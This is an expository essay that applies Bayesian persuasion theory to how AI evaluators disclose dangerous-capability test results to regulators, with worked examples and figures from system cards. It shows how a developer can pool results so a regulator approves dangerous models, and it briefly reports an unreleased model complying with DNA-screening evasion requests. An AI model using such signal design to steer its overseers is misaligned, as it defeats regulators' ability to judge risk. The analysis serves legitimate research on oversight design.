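# Bayesian persuasion and the disclosure of dangerous-capability evaluation results: when withholding part of the signal beats full disclosure

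## Who tests frontier models, who acts on the results, and what can be disclosed

Bayesian persuasion is an economic theory of influence through information. One party, the sender, decides in advance what another party, the receiver, will be able to learn about an unknown fact. The receiver reads the resulting message, revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, and acts. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the theory in 2011, and others have since applied it to subjects including school grades and bank supervision. Its best-known finding is that a sender who never lies can still gain by withholding some information.

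People who test advanced AI systems face a version of the sender's problem in Bayesian persuasion. Before a company releases a new model, its staff and sometimes outsiders run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon, mounting a cyberattack or automating AI research. The evaluator, meaning whoever runs or assesses these tests and reports on them, usually knows more than the regulator or executive who has to act on the report. It isn't obvious whether the evaluator should pass on everything it knows. No published paper appears to have solved this exact problem, so an answer has to draw on the general theory and on AI papers about related questions.

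### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to do so. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model could do if someone misused it. Testers often use a version without the usual safeguards, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is.

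Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model that the company released in September, shows what comes out of such testing. (A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and safeguards.) On biology, some of the results were these:

| Test | Result | Anthropic's mark for a notable or worrying result |
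|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks: designing the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish | 0.81 and 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening done by synthesis companies | all five criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | all 10, by at least one method |
| Biology experts' rating of the help they got, from 0 to 4 | median of 2 | none given; 4 stands for a world-leading expert |

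Anthropic then uses the scores and expert ratings to judge whether a model has reached either of two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the scarce specialists a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

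That second judgement rested largely on what the experts saw: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and errors that only a specialist would catch. It cannot be calculated from the scores. Some evidence pointed the other way. In an exercise on a hypothetical crop disease, the best team of general biologists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same verdict on the next version of the model but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. Another outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

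OpenAI similarly uses two labels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many tests by the label they help decide. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in that area. In expert-led testing, it had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working exploits for them.

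A test result is only evidence of how dangerous a model is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a task proves a capability, but failure is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a better method might have drawn it out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws in a benchmark. With better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

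*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula for how far tests are likely to understate danger. It places danger on a single scale and uses the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance that they understate the true danger by g units or more is e^(−kg). The estimate is therefore at least one unit too low 37% of the time when k = 1 and 5% of the time when k = 3. The formula assumes that tests never overstate danger, but real tests can. Anthropic warns that its DNA screening test can give a passing grade to designs that would never yield a working virus.

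### The parties and what they want

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, with outside testers contributing to its risk findings and launch decisions. A developer is therefore often both evaluator and receiver, with one team reporting results to another that decides on release. The company earns money and stays competitive by releasing early, but it also stands to lose a great deal if someone traces a disaster to its model.

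Outside evaluators have a different mix of motives. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early variant, with the separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused all of them. The developer was the receiver that mattered here. SecureBio controlled its own methods but needed OpenAI's permission to access the unreleased model, and any evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. An evaluator whose whole mission is preventing misuse may also want more caution than the public would choose, even if it is independent of the developer.

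Government institutes test models too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by the UK's AI institute and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. A government institute can bring state expertise but may have no power to stop a release. Where that power exists, it belongs to a regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs to receive sensitive reports: the ability to keep them secure, the technical skill to understand them, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence.

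Independence is the hardest of these to guarantee, and a regulator can be more lenient or stricter than the public interest requires. It may be too lenient if it depends on industry for expertise, if it answers to ministers who want national companies to win, or if the harm would fall mostly abroad or after the current officials have left. It also has a reason to be too strict, because it will face an inquiry if it approves a model later used in an attack, but will seldom hear from the patients who would have benefited from a research tool it held back.

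The public has something to lose in both cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked researchers for using its models in ways that could support weapons development. A month earlier, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them stopped harmless work. The developer imposed those restrictions itself, but a regulator can make the same mistake.

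### What an evaluator can hold back

Arguments about disclosure often fail to distinguish three kinds of material. Test results describe what the model did and how well. Test methods include the questions, the scoring and the techniques testers used to draw out a capability. Hazardous technical detail is material such as a working exploit or a protocol for making a pathogen. The public can learn that GPT-6 Astra built browser exploits without getting the exploits, so the need to keep the code secret doesn't justify withholding the finding.

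Results are harder to separate from methods. A regulator who read "5%" in the GPT-4 Turbo example without knowing how hard the testers had tried would have badly misjudged the model. Yet Shevlane and colleagues advise caution about sharing elicitation techniques, which a bad actor could reuse, and suggest keeping some tests private so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Even a result published without its methods can help attackers or rivals.

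One of the four ways an evaluator can withhold results is to make them coarser, which is the form closest to the economic theory. The evaluator gives the same report for different findings, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Economists call this pooling. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology, so nobody could tell from the ratings alone which is the more capable attacker. A verdict of "not CB-2" with no further detail also pools different findings. When Anthropic reached that verdict on the earlier Mythos 5, it added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Without that remark, a regulator would have had no warning that the model was close to the threshold.

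A developer can also show the results to fewer readers. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share details of how they build and train their models only with governments, and share evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and other developers that report in return. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted, omitting information that some readers saw in full. Restricting the readership can leave the regulator fully informed, whereas giving the regulator a coarser report always leaves it knowing less.

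Delayed disclosure releases the same content at a later date. SecureBio gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October 2026 and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. The delay gave OpenAI time to fix a weakness before anyone could exploit it, but it also meant the model was on sale for 15 days before the public could read the summary.

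Publishing nothing is the bluntest way to withhold results and the most ambiguous for readers, because a missing report could mean that nobody ran the test, that the test found nothing, or that it found something awkward. Developers sometimes give a reason for saying less. Anthropic, for example, says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Laws in some jurisdictions now limit how much a developer may withhold.

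### When "better" means better for whom

In a hypothetical example, a model's *state* is either dangerous or safe. Before reading any report, the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous; this is its *prior*. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, 30 are dangerous, and the test flags 24 of them along with 7 of the 70 safe ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of danger to 24 in 31, or about 77%, and a clear result lowers it to 6 in 69, or about 9%. These revised probabilities are *posteriors*.

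Suppose the public loses 10 units when a dangerous model is released and 2 when a safe one is restricted. The expected losses from releasing and restricting a model are equal when its probability of being dangerous is one in six, or about 17%. A regulator that shares the public's priorities restricts models above this *action threshold* and allows the release of those below it. Without a test, it would restrict all 100 models, for a total loss of 140. With the test, it restricts only the flagged models and the loss falls to 74, of which 60 comes from the six dangerous models the test missed and 14 from the seven safe models it flagged.

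The statistician David Blackwell proved the general version of this in the early 1950s. If one source of information contains everything in another and possibly more, a rational decision-maker does at least as well on average with the richer source, no matter how harmful each kind of mistake is, because it can always ignore the extra information. This holds only on average, so a single report may still mislead, as with those six missed models. The result applies to a decision-maker acting alone, with the tests held fixed.

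The same test leads to different outcomes when regulators have different priorities. A regulator that counts only 4 of the 10 units of harm restricts a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is above a threshold of 33%. Without the test, it would approve all 100 models, causing the public 300 units of harm. A regulator that counts the loss from restricting a safe model as 0.5 instead of 2 has a threshold of about 5%. Even after a clear result, the chance that a model is dangerous is 9%, so this regulator restricts every model, and the public is no better off than without the test.

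A *disclosure policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines which report follows each test result. The rule may choose between reports at random, with set probabilities. *Full disclosure* is the policy under which the receiver learns everything the evaluator learned about the state, although the evaluator's own knowledge of the state is incomplete. *Commitment* means that the evaluator cannot depart from its policy once it has seen the result. Suppose the rule attaches the label "no concern" to every safe model and, at random, to one dangerous model in ten. If the regulator knows the rule, the label does not deceive it, because it can work out how likely a model with that label is to be dangerous. The evaluator would be lying if it used the label where the rule forbids it. In unverifiable talk, which economists call *cheap talk*, the evaluator has no binding rule and chooses its words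 after seeing the result, and the regulator cannot check them. A sensible regulator discounts such words to the extent that the evaluator has something to gain from them.

In practice, commitment is partial. Anthropic published numerical marks for several of its CB-1 tests. Its CB-2 verdict is a judgement, and it reports having updated the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. The update may be justified, but a rule that Anthropic can rewrite is a weaker commitment than Bayesian persuasion assumes.

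Whether withholding beats full disclosure therefore has to be judged separately for the evaluator, the regulator and the public. The evaluator benefits when the regulator does what the evaluator wants more often. The regulator benefits when its decisions lead to a lower average loss, judged by its own priorities, and Blackwell's result shows that in the simple case withholding cannot reduce that loss. For the public, what matters is the harm and lost benefit that follow from the regulator's decisions. If the regulator weighs these as the public does, reads the reports correctly, and is the only one who reacts to them, keeping results from it cannot help the public either. Withholding can help the public only if one of those conditions fails, or if the tests change once the testers know what they will have to reveal.

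## How an evaluator's choice of signal changes a regulator's decision

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces its theory with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows the prosecutor's goal and reasons correctly, yet the prosecutor wins twice as many convictions as he would if his investigation always established the truth. The arithmetic is the same if an evaluator replaces the prosecutor and a regulator replaces the judge.

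The evaluator and the regulator start from the same prior. The game then has five steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a disclosure policy, and the regulator sees which one it has chosen.
2. Testing produces a result, which depends on the state.
3. The evaluator sends the report that the policy prescribes for that result.
4. The regulator works out its posterior from the prior, the policy and the report.
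5. The regulator takes the action that is best for it at that posterior. In a tie, it takes the one the evaluator prefers.

If the evaluator were not bound by a commitment in step 3 and could choose its words after seeing the result, it would never gain more than it does in this game and might gain much less.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the state to choose a signal. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, compare the sender to a doctor, who can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has. An evaluator can therefore limit what the regulator learns in two ways. It can run a precise test and pool the results, or run a less precise test and publish everything. The prosecutor does the second, so a rule that forces evaluators to publish all their results would not stop him, because his choice of test already limits what the results can reveal.

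### A cautious evaluator and an eager developer

In Example A, the evaluator wants the regulator to restrict every model because it is very worried about misuse. The prior probability that a model is dangerous is 0.3. The regulator considers releasing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one equally bad, so it restricts a model when the posterior probability of danger is at least 0.5. Testing is perfect, so the evaluator only has to choose what to report. If it reports nothing, the regulator releases every model. Under full disclosure, the regulator restricts only the dangerous models, which are 30 in every 100.

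The evaluator can do better by reporting "dangerous" for all 30 dangerous models and for a random 3/7 of the 70 safe ones, which is another 30. The regulator's posterior probability that a model with this label is dangerous is then exactly 0.5, so it restricts all 60. It knows that half of them are safe but can't tell which. If the evaluator labelled even one more safe model "dangerous", the posterior would fall below 0.5 and the regulator would release all 61.

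The regulator's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior, which limits what the evaluator can do. Here a posterior of 0.5 occurs 60% of the time and a posterior of 0 the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The evaluator can't make a rational regulator more worried on average under any policy, but can control how the worry is spread. Full disclosure makes the regulator certain about 30 models, when a posterior of 0.5 would have been enough to get each of them restricted.

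Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a set of posteriors only has to average to the prior for some policy to produce it. The probability that the policy sends a given report in a given state is the state's probability after that report, times the report's overall frequency, divided by the state's prior probability. For safe models and the label "dangerous", that is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7.

Example B reverses the evaluator's motive. A developer tests its own models and wants approval for all of them. The prior probability that a model is dangerous is 0.6, and the regulator approves a model only if the posterior is 0.2 or less, as it would if it considered releasing a dangerous model four times as bad as restricting a safe one. With no report, the regulator approves nothing. Under full disclosure, it approves the 40 safe models in every 100. The developer's best policy is to pass all the safe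 models and 1/6 of the dangerous ones. Of the 50 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, so the posterior is exactly 0.2 and the regulator approves all 50. As a result, 10% of all the models tested are dangerous and get released.

Let p be the prior probability of danger and t the regulator's action threshold. An evaluator that always wants restriction can get it with probability p/t when p is below t. A developer that always wants approval can get it with probability (1 − p)/(1 − t) when p is above t. If the regulator would already do what the evaluator wants, the evaluator's best policy is to report nothing.

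The theory can also allow for imperfect tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest treating the most informative result the sender could obtain as the state. Suppose the cautious evaluator in Example A uses the test from the earlier hypothetical, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Full disclosure of the test results leads to restriction 31% of the time. The evaluator can raise that to about 52% by giving some clear results the same report as the flagged ones. The gain is smaller than with a perfect test because a flag is weaker evidence of danger, so the evaluator can combine fewer clear results with the flagged ones before the regulator stops restricting.

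### What the regulator gets out of it

In Example A, the regulator loses 1 unit for each mistake. In Example B, it loses 4 units for releasing a dangerous model and 1 unit for restricting a safe one. The comparison of policies below is per 100 models.

| Policy | Models restricted | Dangerous models released | Safe models restricted | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no report | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
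| A: full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: evaluator's best | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B: no report | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| B: full disclosure | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: developer's best | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

In both examples, the regulator does no better than if the evaluator did not exist. One of the two reports leads it to do what it would have done anyway, and the other changes its decision but leaves it exactly indifferent between the two actions, so it gains nothing. The evaluator gets all the benefit of the testing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same when a seller designs a product trial. Customers who buy are only just willing to, and the seller captures all of their surplus.

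By Blackwell's result, the policies can't leave a rational regulator worse off than with no report. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion doesn't hurt the receiver in its model either, where the receiver acts on a biased belief. But the regulator may also gain nothing. The earlier regulator, for example, shares the public's priorities and restricts models whose probability of being dangerous is above one in six. With a prior of 0.3 again, a developer with a perfect test would pass the 70 safe models and 14 of the 30 dangerous ones. At 10 units each, those 14 would cause a public loss of 140, the same as restricting every model without testing. The imperfect test, fully disclosed, reduced the loss to 74, so it serves the public better here than a perfect test whose results the developer filters.

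The simplest way for the regulator to keep some of the benefit is to choose the test. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) describes an approval game in which the sender cares only about approval. When the receiver knows how accurate a test the sender can run, and can choose which test is run, it picks the most accurate one. In Example B, that would cut the regulator's loss from 40 to zero.

A regulator can also gather its own evidence. If it is indifferent between its options, even a little extra information is useful, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note of their judge, although a sender who expects the regulator to have that information will design a different policy. Weak evidence may not help if the evaluator can see it too. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a government that wants a firm to invest. The firm loses 1 if conditions are bad and gains 0.55 if they are good, and the two are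 equally likely. A private signal that is right 60% of the time doesn't reduce the government's influence, because the firm would not invest based on that signal alone. At 70% the influence starts to shrink, and at 100% it is gone. By the same reasoning, if the developer in Example B can observe the regulator's own test, that test must be right at least six times in seven, for dangerous and safe models alike, to make any difference.

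Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a stronger remedy in a footnote. If the receiver can commit too, it can force the sender to reveal everything by threatening to take the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remains. The regulator in Example B would have to announce that it will approve only models that are certain to be safe, and then reject a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even though it would rather approve it. Su, Kempe and Subramanian consider a milder constraint, a limit on how often the receiver can take the sender's preferred action. Intuitively, a developer facing a cap on approvals might reveal more if it also prefers its approvals to go to safe models.

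Restricting what the evaluator can learn sometimes helps the regulator. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (2019) shows that, with two actions, whenever such a restriction can benefit the receiver (here, the regulator), the best one produces the same outcome as if the receiver were persuading the sender (the evaluator). A restriction would achieve nothing in Examples A and B, because an evaluator that wants the same action whatever the state would dilute a weaker result until the regulator was indifferent again.

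### Reading the best policy off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the regulator's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the evaluator's expected payoff at that posterior. In Example A, the payoff is 1 if the regulator restricts and 0 if it doesn't, so the graph is flat at 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and flat at 1 from 0.5 onwards.

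A policy with two reports corresponds to two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior. Its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. Under full disclosure, the points are the two ends of the graph, and the line between them has a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The line from the left end to the top of the step, at a posterior of 0.5, has a height of 0.6 at the prior, and no other pair of points gives a higher one.

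Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave closure* of the payoff, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the payoff everywhere and never bends upwards, like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. The theorem is that the evaluator's highest attainable payoff equals the height of the concave closure at the prior. The evaluator gains from reporting something only where the closure lies above the payoff. In Example A, the closure climbs from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. In Example B, it is flat at 1 up to 0.2, then falls in a straight line to 0, passing through 0.5 at the prior of 0.6.

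The graph also shows that the evaluator's best choice depends on the regulator's prior. If the prior in Example A were 0.55, the closure and the payoff would coincide, and the cautious evaluator would prefer to publish nothing. Under full disclosure, the regulator would restrict 45 fewer models in every 100, because it would learn which ones it could safely release.

The graph works only for two or three possible states. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) provides a way to check a policy without it, by assigning each state a price. A policy is optimal if there are prices at which no mixture of states gives the evaluator more than the average price of those states, weighted by their shares, and every mixture the policy uses gives exactly that average. In Example A, a dangerous model has a price of 2, because it leads to its own restriction and that of one safe model pooled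 with it, and a safe model has a price of 0. Since 30% of models are dangerous, the evaluator's payoff is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, the same as before. In Example B, a safe model has a price of 1.25, because it leads to its own approval and a quarter of a dangerous model's.

### Why a report can be a recommendation

In Example A, the evaluator could have written "restrict" instead of "dangerous" on the 60 models and "release" on the other 40 without changing the result. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if an evaluator can get a payoff from some policy, it can get the same payoff from one whose reports are recommended actions that the regulator follows.

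An evaluator never needs more reports than the regulator has actions. Suppose a developer in Example B uses three reports, after which the probability of danger is 5%, 15% or 90%. The regulator approves models with either of the first two, since both probabilities are below its threshold of 20%. If the developer replaces those two reports with a single report, "approve", the regulator's posterior after it is an average of 5% and 15%. This is still below the threshold, so the regulator approves the same models as before. The evaluator can merge the reports that lead to any other action in the same way.

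This makes the best policy much easier to calculate. The evaluator only has to choose how often to recommend each action in each state, subject to what Bergemann and Morris call *obedience*, which requires that no other action would serve the regulator better once it hears the recommendation. Suppose the evaluator in Example A recommends restriction for a share d of dangerous models and a share s of safe ones. The regulator obeys if 0.3d is at least as large as 0.7s, meaning that at least half of the models recommended for restriction are dangerous. The evaluator wants to maximize 0.3d + 0.7s, so it sets d to 1, which loosens the constraint, and then raises s to 3/7, the highest value the constraint allows. In Example B, obedience limits the share of dangerous models that pass to one-sixth of the share of safe models that pass. Such problems are linear programs, which computers solve quickly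 even when there are many states and actions.

Merging reports is harmless only if the regulator has a single decision to make. A regulator that must also decide where to send its inspectors would want to know whether a model passed at 5% or at 15%. Similarly, a regulator choosing just between release and restriction needs Anthropic's caveat about its verdict on Mythos 5 only if the caveat could change that choice, but a regulator deciding how soon to demand new tests would find it useful either way.

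### When full disclosure is the evaluator's best policy

The shape of the payoff graph determines how much an evaluator should reveal. If the graph is convex (bends upwards), a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve, so spreading the posteriors out always helps and full disclosure is best. If the graph is concave, spreading them out always hurts, so the evaluator should reveal nothing. The step graphs in Examples A and B are neither convex nor concave, and partial disclosure is best there.

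The evaluator's expected payoff changes smoothly with the regulator's belief when the regulator sets the strictness of its rules on a scale instead of choosing between two actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist and a politician fits this case. Let danger run from 0 to 1, and let the regulator set strictness equal to the level of danger it expects. The evaluator's ideal strictness is a weighted average of the true danger and a fixed value above 1, say 1.5. Its loss is the square of the distance between this ideal and the regulator's choice.

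Suppose a model's danger is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the regulator sets strictness equal to the expected danger. An evaluator whose ideal strictness puts a weight of 0.8 on the true danger and 0.2 on a fixed point of 1.5 wants 0.3 for the harmless model and 1.1 for the dangerous one. Its average squared loss is 0.05 under full disclosure and 0.20 if it reveals nothing, so it discloses. An evaluator with a weight of only 0.2 on the true danger wants 1.2 and 1.4. Its losses are 0.80 and 0.65, so it withholds the result. Full disclosure is better for the evaluator whenever its weight on the true danger exceeds one-half, however extreme the fixed point is. An evaluator can therefore want much stricter rules than the regulator and still disclose everything.

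Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the sender's and receiver's preferences closer together always raises the sender's payoff but can make its reports either more or less informative. If the regulator in Example A became more cautious and lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, the evaluator could get about 86 models in 100 restricted instead of 60, but only 35% of the models labelled "dangerous" would be dangerous. At a threshold of 0.3, the evaluator would have no reason to report anything.

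Convexity guarantees full disclosure but isn't necessary for it. The exact condition, which Dworczak and Kolotilin derive from their prices, is that at every possible posterior the evaluator's payoff is no higher than what it would expect from then revealing the state. With two states, the graph of its payoff must never rise above the straight line between its ends. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) explains the condition by considering an evaluator whose report has brought the regulator to some intermediate belief. If the evaluator would never prefer stopping at such a belief to revealing everything, no policy that leaves the regulator in doubt can beat full disclosure. The condition doesn't depend on the prior, so an evaluator that meets it should disclose everything whatever the regulator believed at the start.

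If the evaluator and the regulator want the same action in every state, withholding gains the evaluator nothing, because full disclosure already gets it the action it wants. This holds even if they disagree about how bad each mistake is. For example, suppose an evaluator with the public's priorities faces the lenient regulator from earlier, which restricts only above 33%. The evaluator's payoff jumps upwards where the regulator starts to restrict, so the payoff's graph isn't convex. But withholding still can't beat full disclosure, because the payoff counts only losses and so is never above zero, which is what full disclosure gives.

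That agreement has to cover everything the evaluator can observe. With the imperfect test, a model with a clear result still has a 9% chance of being dangerous. A very cautious evaluator, which would restrict any model with more than a 5% chance, wants to restrict these models, but the lenient regulator wants to release them. The evaluator therefore gains by withholding part of the signal, even though both would restrict every model they knew to be dangerous and release every one they knew to be safe. If the evaluator flagged about 55 of the 69 clear models as well as the 31 already flagged, the regulator would restrict about 86 models in 100 instead of 31.

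The regulator must also understand the evaluator's disclosure policy. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a person with the same goals. They consider naive readers, who take each fact at face value and ignore why the algorithm picked it. In simulations using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, showing such readers up to ten well-chosen features of each home led to better price estimates than showing all 43. More information can therefore mislead someone who combines it badly, even when nobody intends to mislead them. Because the study used simulated readers and house prices, it is only weak evidence of how often regulators make this kind of mistake.

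A regulator may not know the evaluator's policy and may have to infer it from past reports. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem, using safety alerts as one example, and finds that the sender has to balance hiding information against making its rule easy to learn. Random labelling of 3/7 of safe models would be hard to learn from a few dozen reports, particularly if the regulator seldom finds out which restricted models were safe.

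With more than two levels of danger, the two sides can agree about the mildest and most severe cases but disagree about those in between, which is where combining levels could begin to help the public. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022), in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, analyse this setting for a regulator that sets strictness on a scale and has a single best choice at every posterior. They prove that an evaluator can always reach its highest payoff with reports that each combine at most two levels. Under their conditions, revealing nothing is almost never optimal when there are three or more levels.

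## When combining severity levels helps the public, and when it backfires

An evaluator that wants only what is best for the public may have a reason to withhold results if the regulator is too lenient. With three levels of danger, such a regulator may restrict models at the highest level but release those at the middle level. The evaluator can try to prevent this by not revealing which of those two levels a model is in.

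### A lenient regulator and three levels of harm

In Example C, a perfect test sorts models into three levels. Out of every 100 models, 60 are harmless, 30 are moderate and would each cause 4 units of harm if released, and 10 are severe and would each cause 20. Restricting any model deprives the public of 3 units of benefit, so the public wants the regulator to restrict the moderate and severe models. The regulator, however, acts as if the lost benefit were 8 units, so it restricts a model if and only if it expects releasing it to cause at least 8 units of harm.

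With no report, the regulator expects 3.2 units of harm from each model and releases them all. Under full disclosure, it restricts only the 10 severe models. Compared with releasing everything, this saves the public 17 units of harm per severe model, or an average of 1.7 per model tested. By the regulator's own measure, the saving is 12 units per severe model, or an average of 1.2 per model tested.

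Suppose the evaluator instead reports both moderate and severe models as "dangerous". The 40 models in this group would cause 30 × 4 + 10 × 20 = 320 units of harm, an average of exactly 8, so the regulator restricts them all. The public's gain rises to 2.0. No policy could do better, because the regulator now restricts exactly the models whose harm exceeds the cost of restriction. The regulator's own gain falls to zero.

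The improvement is small compared with what the evaluator puts at risk. Restricting a moderate model saves the public 1 unit, while restricting a severe one saves 17. If the regulator decides that the combined group isn't worth restricting, it releases the severe models along with the moderate ones.

An early version of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, by Kolotilin, Li and colleagues, includes a benevolent sender and a good, such as cigarettes, whose use affects people other than the buyer. A lenient regulator is like the smoker in that others bear part of the harm.

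Pooling can also correct a regulator that is too strict. Suppose moderate models each caused only 2 units of harm, less than the loss from restricting one, but the regulator acted as if that loss were 1. It would restrict any model it knew to be moderate. If the evaluator gave moderate and harmless models the same report, the average harm in that group would be about 0.67, so the regulator would release all 90.

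Both versions depend on the regulator having only two options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies limited options as a general reason that pooling can be useful, because a policymaker who picks from a short list cannot adjust finely to small changes in belief. Suppose the regulator in Example C could also require safeguards that prevent 4 units of harm per dangerous model. The safeguards place a burden of 1 unit on the public, which the regulator exaggerates in the same proportion as before, to about 2.7. Under full disclosure, the regulator would restrict the severe models and require safeguards on the moderate ones, for a public gain of 2.6. If the evaluator pooled the two levels, the regulator would prefer safeguards for the whole group. The severe models would then go on sale and still cause most of their harm, and the public would gain only 1.2.

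Pooling severity levels is therefore unlikely to help when a regulator can impose graded measures. In *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure*, Catonini and Stepanov (2025) also find that full disclosure is the sender's best policy under assumptions common in economic models of one party acting on another's behalf. Example C is possible, but nothing in the theory suggests that it is typical.

### When the evaluator doesn't know the threshold

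The evaluator in Example C knows that the regulator's threshold is exactly 8. A real evaluator would have to estimate it from past decisions and public statements. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the threshold is above 4 and no higher than 20. Under full disclosure, the regulator restricts severe models wherever the threshold falls in this range, and the public gains 1.7. Pooling all the moderate models with the severe ones gains the public 2.0 if the threshold is at most 8 and nothing if it is higher. The evaluator should pool only if it is more than 85% confident that the threshold is at most 8, since 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7.

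The evaluator can allow a margin for error by pooling fewer moderate models, chosen at random, and reporting the rest as moderate. If it pools 15 of the 30 moderate models, the group's expected harm rises to 10.4, and the public gains 1.85 if the regulator restricts the group. Because that gain is less than 2.0, the evaluator needs to be more confident, about 92%, but only that the threshold is no higher than 10.4.

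| Moderate models pooled with the 10 severe ones | Expected harm in the group | Public gain if the regulator restricts the group | Confidence needed to beat full disclosure | Average gain if every threshold from 4 to 20 is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 20 | 1.70 | none | 1.70 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.80 | 94% | 0.90 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 1.85 | 92% | 0.74 |
| 22 | 9 | 1.92 | 89% | 0.60 |
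| 30 | 8 | 2.00 | 85% | 0.50 |

An evaluator that can rule out thresholds above 9 can pool 22 moderate models for a gain of 1.92 without any risk from the threshold. Only the threshold's highest possible value matters, so uncertainty about how low it might be does no damage.

In the last column, the evaluator knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 20. A report that leads the regulator to expect m units of harm, with m above 4, then produces an average public gain of (m − 4)/16 × (m − 3). The first factor is the chance that the regulator restricts, and the second is the benefit if it does. This curve bends upwards, so full disclosure beats every form of pooling.

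Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, work out the best policy for many other beliefs about the threshold. They study *upper censorship*, a rule that reveals the exact state below a cutoff and gives every state above it the same report. Here, the evaluator would report the exact harm of models below the cutoff and call every model above it "dangerous". Lowering the cutoff adds a less harmful model to the "dangerous" group. The regulator may then restrict that model too, but because the group's average harm is lower, the regulator is less likely to restrict any model in it. The best cutoff balances these two effects.

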